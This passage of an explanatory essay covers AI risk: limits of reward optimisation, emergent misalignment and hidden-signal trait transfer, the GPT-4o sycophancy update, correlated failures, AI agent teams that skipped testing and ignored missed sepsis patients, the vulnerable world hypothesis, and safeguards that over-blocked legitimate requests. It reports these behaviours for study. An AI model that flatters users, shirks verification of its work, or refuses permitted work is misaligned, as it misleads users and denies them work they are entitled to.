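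However, the benefit of more data grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support takes about a trillion comparisons and four times as much optimisation. Optimising further than the data supports risks making the answers worse.

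Developers can stop optimising before that point, in which case the theorem's assumption of unlimited optimisation does not hold. Marklund and colleagues proved that a suitably limited agent can improve on the starting point even with a poor goal. However, limiting the agent means giving up some of the benefits a more capable system could bring.

That assumption also fails if a system makes a different mistake each time it attempts a hard task, instead of steadily pursuing the wrong goal. In the ten-unit example, a robot that wanders between (4, 6) and (6, 4) is never more than about 0.04 below the best value. One that moves a unit towards *a* each time reaches (9, 1) in four moves and loses about 1. OpenAI's reversed reward shows the same difference, since incoherent text would have been useless but fairly harmless. Erratic errors don't cancel out if one is irreversible, though, and a system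 that is erratic on the hardest tasks may be quite consistent on easier ones.

### When a model learns more than the lesson

The theorem concerns a system that pursues exactly the goal its designers gave it. Training can also teach a model something much broader than its designers intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models on computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions. This effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

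The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, so flawed code alone cannot explain it. The models seem to have picked up on the purpose behind the examples, and giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies a bad one. This complicates the hope that newer models will infer what people mean, because a model that can infer a good purpose from a few examples may also infer a bad one.

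Filtering the training data may not be enough to prevent this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. In both experiments researchers chose the harmful training deliberately, but a developer who checked data carelessly might do something similar by accident.

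### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first explained, in a statement reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

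OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The software developer Simon Willison quoted another passage, in which OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy.

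OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers concentrated on tone and style and were not explicitly told to look for flattery. Some felt the model was slightly off. But users had responded well in trials, so the company released it, and the mistake reached a great many people at once.

GPT-4o was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which were a proxy for helpfulness but left out honesty. People often enjoy agreement, so the model could get more approval by being less candid. It could probably have explained why flattery can be bad for people, but it still learned to flatter them.

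The quick withdrawal supports a different reply to the theorem, which is that people can correct a goal while the system is in use. This reply rejects the assumption that the proxy never changes, which Marklund and colleagues also make. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a version of their model in which the person checks the robot at regular intervals and may change the proxy or switch the robot off. Someone who finds the robot at (9, 1) can tell it to count *b* instead. Moving one unit back raises the true value from 2.20 to 2.77.

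They proved that repeated corrections can produce steady improvement if the person always chooses the goods that matter most at that moment, and if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react, and doesn't interfere with the corrections. If the robot may waste resources, the best result the person can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off at once.

OpenAI met the condition about speed well enough, because flattery does its damage gradually and the company could restore an earlier version of the model. But an agent that loosened an electricity grid's safety thresholds might cause a blackout before anyone checked the new settings.

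## One mistake repeated across many copies

A mistake in a goal or a line of code does more damage when many machines act on it. Identical copies of a system all contain the same flaw, and systems from different companies may contain it too if their makers used the same data or methods. A *correlated failure* happens when many systems fail at once because they share a flaw. Machines can also act on a mistake so quickly that nobody has time to step in.

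### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose a thousand hospitals each use a different system for choosing drug doses, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals will have a failure each year, give or take 3, and the chance of 20 or more is roughly 3 in 1,000. If all the hospitals switch to one shared model with the same 1 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is still 10 failures a year. But now all thousand hospitals fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other years.

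If every failure did the same amount of harm, sharing a model would not change the expected harm. Sharing is worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures. For instance, hospitals can send patients to their neighbours, and the country may have enough spare room to cover for 50 failed hospitals. Independent failures would practically never exceed that number. With a shared model, failures would exceed it by 950 hospitals about once a century, an average of 9.5 uncovered hospitals a year. Even a shared model that failed a tenth as often would leave an average of 0.95 hospitals uncovered a year.

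The shared model is better when the first failure does nearly all the harm. If every hospital holds the same password to a national database, a leak from one is as bad as a leak from all of them. With independent systems, at least one leak a year is almost certain, whereas the shared model leaks once a century on average. A shared fault can also take less work to repair, because engineers have to find it only once.

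Most real systems lie somewhere between complete independence and complete sharing. For *n* hospitals that each fail with probability *p*, the typical distance from the average is

spread = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals' failures, from 0 for independent systems to 1 for a single shared one. A correlation of 0.1 sounds slight, but with a thousand hospitals it raises the spread from about 3 to about 32.

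### Two failures without advanced AI

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Computer Weekly reported in *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* that the update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, which works out to about 100,000 a minute.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software was written to use 21 inputs, while another part supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February. Nobody noticed because the tests and all earlier updates of this kind allowed any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The July update was the first to require checking that input, and the software crashed when it tried to read a value that did not exist. Falcon contains AI models, but this part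 of it used rules written by the company's engineers.

On one computer, the mistake would have been a nuisance. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. But the July update was a quick response to new threats, and such updates skipped those stages. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. About 99 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

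Speed caused most of the damage at Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new trading code in late July 2012, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned the old program on. Knight's programmers had also moved the function that signaled to the old program when an order was complete, and had never retested the program.

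When the market opened on 1 August, the old program kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

People had several chances to stop the error. Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw the unwanted shares piling up at the opening, but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old program on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Wiener had warned of this kind of failure in 1960.

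### Harm from sharing when nothing breaks

A farm that grows a single crop can lose everything to one disease. The equivalent in decision-making is *algorithmic monoculture*, where many people or firms rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm doesn't break down. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

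They proved that some algorithms more accurate than the recruiters have an odd property. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, and yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their recruiters. The proof needs two conditions:

1. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on the same list.
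2. The firm that hires later does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

In an invented example of how this can happen, one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent of the time and last 25 percent of the time. For the algorithm, the figures are 55, 25 and 20 percent.

| Firm A uses | Firm B uses | A hires the excellent applicant | B hires the excellent applicant | Either firm does |
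|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 44.4% | 39.1% | 83.4% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm, and firm B then gains by copying it, which raises its result from 39.1 to 40.0. But both end up slightly worse off than when they started. If the shared algorithm ranks the excellent applicant last, neither firm hires her, whereas a separate ranking would give her a second chance. The best result comes when one firm uses the algorithm and the other doesn't.

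The loss in this example is only about one percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But both models measure the total quality of the people hired, so we can learn little from them about an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

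### Different models with similar errors

An employer who chooses a different company's model to avoid monoculture may gain less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. In a larger set, covering 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

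Someone who checks for errors by comparing two models' answers would miss many of them. When both models were wrong, their answers in the smaller set differed only 40 percent of the time, whereas random errors would have differed 67 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. But accurate models tended to share errors even when their makers and designs differed, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

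Part of this agreement may be harmless. People and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues also used models from 2025 and earlier.

They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers picked at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Many of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful recruiters would have turned them down too. But a good applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try.

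### Teams of copies

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model work together, and might hope the copies will catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often did worse than a single agent. The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

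The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. But greater capability does not always widen the gap. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

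The agents' transcripts suggest that teams' lower safety scores reflect what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people are less likely to act when others could act instead. The scores alone couldn't show this, because safety conflicted with cost and a team might just have cared more about cost. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they found that it was missing patients, they were more likely to treat the problem as somebody else's job. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in safety scores. The link was weaker on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task.

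### When AI makes errors rarer

None of these cases shows that AI increases total harm from error, because a system whose copies all make the same mistakes may also make far fewer of them. The best evidence of this comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

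Outside researchers have reached a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. When crashes without injuries are included, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company published the mileage needed for such a comparison.

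Yet the same cars have repeatedly made a mistake that few human drivers make. In April 2026 Waymo taxis drove into closed freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix, and in May they did it seven times in one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. They passed cones, flashing lights and signs closing the ramps, as The Next Web reported in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation driving system. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

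Waymo stopped its freeway rides and gradually resumed them from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company then recorded eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Another car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and one of the faults still had no fix. Waymo says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

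If Waymo's injury crash rate stays 82 percent below the human rate all year, a shared fault would cancel that year's benefit only if it raised the rate to roughly 300 times the human rate for a full day. A fault that made every car ignore red lights might do that, but driving into closed lanes has not come close to that rate. On present evidence, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars prevents injuries.

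The record is less informative about rare faults that would affect the whole fleet. Millions of miles are a good test of errors that happen separately on different streets, but if every car runs the same software on the same day, their miles are not separate tests for a hidden fault in that software. CrowdStrike's software ran on millions of computers for months before an update exposed the missing value. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so older miles may not describe the present system.

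Medical diagnosis may offer a larger benefit, but the evidence so far is weaker. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent to 47 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

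The physicians had a harder task than their jobs usually give them. Specialists or teams normally handle such cases, and the study included neither, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). It added that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying language models, not from Microsoft's way of combining them. The study also measured diagnoses in a simulation and did not show how patients would fare. A hospital study is planned, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

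Correlated errors would reduce the AI system's advantage for patients who seek several opinions. If three doctors were each right 47 percent of the time and erred independently, at least one would be right in 85 percent of cases. Three hospitals using identical copies of an 80 percent accurate system would reach the right diagnosis only 80 percent of the time if the copies always agreed. This comparison overstates the benefit of seeing three doctors, because nearly all doctors misdiagnose certain illnesses and the patient would have to know which doctor to believe. Most patients would probably still do better with the AI system, but those it misdiagnosed could get the same wrong answer wherever they went.

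### Limiting the spread of a mistake

Releasing a system gradually reduces how many copies a mistake reaches before somebody notices. If CrowdStrike had sent its July update to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than eight million. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages, with a waiting period between them, and lets customers choose when to accept them. However, computers waiting for a security update remain open to new attacks. Gradual release also works best for faults that appear quickly. If a dosing model slightly raised patients' risk of kidney disease ten years later, the fault would go unnoticed at every stage.

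Rolling back to an earlier version can limit how long a mistake lasts. It worked for OpenAI after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, but Knight's rollback made matters worse because the earlier version contained the fault. Engineers therefore need to know that the old version is safe, preferably by practising the rollback before an emergency.

Using varied systems makes failures smaller but can make them more frequent. In the table below, a thousand hospitals are split equally among several models. Each model has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the failures are independent, and the country can cover for 50 failed hospitals.

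| Number of models | Average failures a year | Chance of more than 50 | Average uncovered hospitals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% | 5.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost 0% | almost 0 |

With ten models, an overload is almost ten times as likely as with one, but much smaller. With twenty, a single failure no longer causes an overload. These benefits depend on the models failing independently, and the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that models with different names often do not. A buyer who wants variety would have to compare the models' errors. Variety may also mean giving some hospitals a less accurate model, which could cause more deaths in ordinary years than variety prevents in a rare disaster.

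A person who can stop the machine is a further safeguard, but only if they have enough time to act. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that would halt trading. At the average pace of that morning, the firm's unwanted positions grew by $2 million in about a second. No employee could have reacted that fast, so people would have had to set an automatic stop in advance and decide afterwards whether to resume trading.

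Whoever is in charge also needs clear authority. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. That agent was another copy of the same model, so it could still have shared the others' blind spots. Waymo could intervene more simply, by withdrawing one ability from every car at once. It took its taxis off the freeways, but they continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

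## Destructive power in the hands of many people

Waymo could take its cars off the freeways because it controlled all of them, but nobody could withdraw a weapon that anyone can build at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if someone invented one. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck, and they cannot uninvent a technology once they have drawn it.

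### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard would then want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would be close to impossible. In Bostrom's optimistic version, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who were merely curious would eventually destroy many cities, and the survivors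 would live under constant surveillance without electricity or glass.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

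1. Preventive policing is limited. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose the act.
2. Global governance is limited. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

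Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts more than a decade. That death toll, as a share of population, is more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology could cause extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

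Easy nukes are an example of a *Type-1 vulnerability*, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, states or other powerful actors have an incentive to use devastating force, for example because whoever strikes first will win. In a *Type-2b vulnerability*, a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating, as it might be if global warming were much worse. Bostrom also includes devastation caused by accident.

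### Counting the attackers

Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a certain weapon if they could. If a million people can use it, the expected number of attackers is 10. If a hundred million can, the number rises to 1,000, even though people are no more malicious.

Whether that many attackers could devastate civilisation depends on how much damage each one does. In a world of 8 billion people, killing 15 percent would mean 1.2 billion deaths. The table shows how many people would need to be able to use a weapon for the expected death toll to reach 1.2 billion, if one in 100,000 of them used it once.

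| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Able people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 120 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1.2 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 100,000 |

So a very destructive weapon can be quite hard to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a world in which it takes five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The table assumes every attack succeeds. If only a tenth did, each figure in the last column would be ten times larger.

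Bostrom argues that reducing the number of willing attackers would help less than one might expect. Suppose nobody knows how many attacks with some future weapon would cause devastation, and the number is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range between 1 and 10,000. With 1,000 attackers, the chance of devastation is 75 percent, and halving them to 500 lowers it only to about 67 percent. However, if each attack killed a fixed number of people, halving the attackers would halve the expected deaths, so it would be well worth doing.

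Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a formula for the extreme case in which a single attack ends civilisation:

median survival in years ≈ 0.7 / (*E* × *P*)

Here *E* is the number of people or groups able to attack, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. An earlier model that Sotos cites set *P* at one in ten million. At that rate, a civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 7,000 years if 1,000 people were able to attack, but only seven years if a million were. The formula assumes that the weapon never fails, that *E* and *P* stay constant, and that everyone is equally likely to attack and acts independently.

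### Ability and motive

If skill and restraint tend to go together, as Amodei suggests, the small number of past attacks is weak evidence of how many people would attack once AI gave them the skill.

Airline pilots offer some evidence, since each could kill hundreds of people at work. Insurance Journal (2022) cites surveys in which 4 to 8 percent of pilots had contemplated suicide, roughly the same as in the general population. Yet deliberate crashes are extremely rare. It lists four before 2013, which killed 389 people, apart from more recent cases such as the Germanwings crash of 2015. Suicidal thoughts are evidently far more common than a willingness to kill a plane full of people. But pilots have passed medical checks and usually fly with a colleague, so people in general might misuse such power more often.

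Some people may acquire a destructive ability because they already want to use it. Sotos points out that a person who learns how to end civilisation because they intend to end it has a *P* of 1, however low the average is. Attackers may also influence one another, because a first attack would give other people the idea.

AI might strengthen people's motive to cause harm as well as their ability. According to Mother Jones (2026), several leaders in threat assessment, the work of identifying people who may turn violent, warned that chatbots can accelerate both violent thinking and planning. One reason is that getting technical information for a plan can make a person feel powerful. Their warning is a professional judgement, and OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm.

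### Sarin, dynamite and the Kalashnikov

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a capable group that wanted to kill on a large scale. It sought nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than the cult's weapons programme aimed to kill. Amodei infers that contagious weapons were beyond even this group's abilities. The case supports Bostrom's claim about motives, but it also shows how much a lack of skill can protect people. Measurements are needed to establish how much of that protection AI removes.

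Simpler weapons have spread much further. In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin uses the term *lethal empowerment* for the way cheap, simple and easily concealed technologies shift power from states to violent groups. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Between then and 1934, anarchists and revolutionaries set off bombs in 52 countries, and attacks became more common as dynamite became cheaper. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union supplied Kalashnikov rifles to allies and proxy forces, and insurgents began to win more often.

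These are correlations, and one reviewer, Luigi Lonardo, complained that Cronin left the causal steps largely implied. Insurgents after 1945 were also fighting empires that the war had weakened. The history still supports the idea that wider access means more attackers, but each attack did limited damage, and neither weapon brought civilisation close to devastation.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous. Many people had told him that guns, germs, planes and hacking made them so, but nobody had shown him a data series with that trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone could kill no more people in 2012 than 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who studies global risks and had found that the lethality of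 weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

Kelly's claim is doubtful because the Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by himself, although an arsonist in an ancient city might have killed as many. Sandberg's finding is better evidence against a steady rise in danger, but much weaker evidence against a black ball, which would break the trend suddenly, as the atomic bomb broke the trend in bomb sizes in 1945.

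### Whether the urn misleads

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's idea with a *Friendly World Hypothesis*, under which people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make their own destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen points out that no ordinary test can settle the matter, because even a cheap invention that killed everyone would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

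A long safe history may also be very weak evidence that no danger exists. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide. Once a chemist there learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start a fire that might spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example illustrates how a danger could stay hidden until scientists discovered it.

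Nielsen argues that a technology's danger depends on what else people have. Fire is easier to deal with in a city that has fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. The urn metaphor is misleading here because it suggests that each ball's colour is fixed. If each invention has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one is 63 percent after 1,000 inventions and approaches certainty as people keep inventing. But if protective inventions halve the risk per draw after every hundred draws, the total chance never exceeds about 18 percent.

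The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn also makes invention look random. New technologies build on older ones, so he proposes that researchers map them in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a car mechanic finding a fault without knowing every part in detail. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen's planet shows a difficulty with mapping. Only someone who already understood the chemistry could put fire on the map, and everyone else would then learn about it from the map.

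Protection also has to arrive in time. If attackers appear on average once every ten years, the chance of an attack before a defence is ready is roughly 10 percent if the defence takes one year to build and 63 percent if it takes ten. Amodei is pessimistic about defence in biology because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. Bostrom warns that a blogger could publish a dangerous method within days of its discovery, whereas international agreements can take decades.

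### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom concludes that general protection would require policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can stop states. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom does not say whether it would be worth having overall.

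The value of surveillance would depend heavily on the weapon. Suppose that, among the hundred million able people and 1,000 attackers from the earlier example, surveillance catches 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. The police would stop 990 attackers and miss ten, and they would also investigate about 100,000 innocent people. If each attacker could kill a million people, surveillance would cut the toll from a billion to 10 million, but it would achieve almost nothing if one attack were enough to end civilisation.

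A government could also turn such a system against its own people. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use it. Nielsen would like researchers to look for "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees of liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, yet technology companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm with such knowledge. He offers no design, but he thinks there is plenty of room for improvement because most existing systems have had little outside oversight.

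Ćirković worries that oppression would create more attackers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel is weak evidence for the effect, and nobody knows how large the effect would be. If surveillance stopped 90 percent of attackers, the number of people attempting attacks would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit.

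National policing would not be enough against the most destructive weapons, because attackers could work from any country that refused to take part. A world authority could compel that country to join, but Bostrom admits that such an authority would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in it, no rival state would be left to show a better way. He says little about such drawbacks, on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for unfamiliar drawbacks.

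### Restricted access

Bostrom also discusses narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Such restrictions can work while a dangerous tool is still scarce, but they fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, as in the easy nukes story.

Anthropic restricts access to its most capable AI in a similar way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research and high-risk tasks such as writing code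 that exploits security flaws. An older Claude model answers those requests instead.

Such blocks also affect people with good intentions. When the first version of Fable came out in June, Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks hindered legitimate users without making anyone safer.

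A restriction can also be short-lived. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient and let only a handful of organisations use the model. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards.

One company's restrictions also do not bind its rivals. Amodei says that some other companies use *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous output, but that nothing requires them to. At Anthropic, classifiers make up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, so a competitor could save money by removing them. Vetting users can also fail. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Ivins was a biodefence researcher, and someone with his credentials would look like an obvious candidate for access.

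### Many hands or few

Limiting a power to a few people reduces the number of possible attackers but makes the faults of those few matter more. If a hundred million people could each kill 1,000 others, and one in 100,000 did, there would be 1,000 attackers and a million deaths. If only 100 people had this power, with the same rate of misuse, the expected toll would be one death. But if concentrating the power also enabled each of the 100 to kill a billion people, the expected toll would again be a million.

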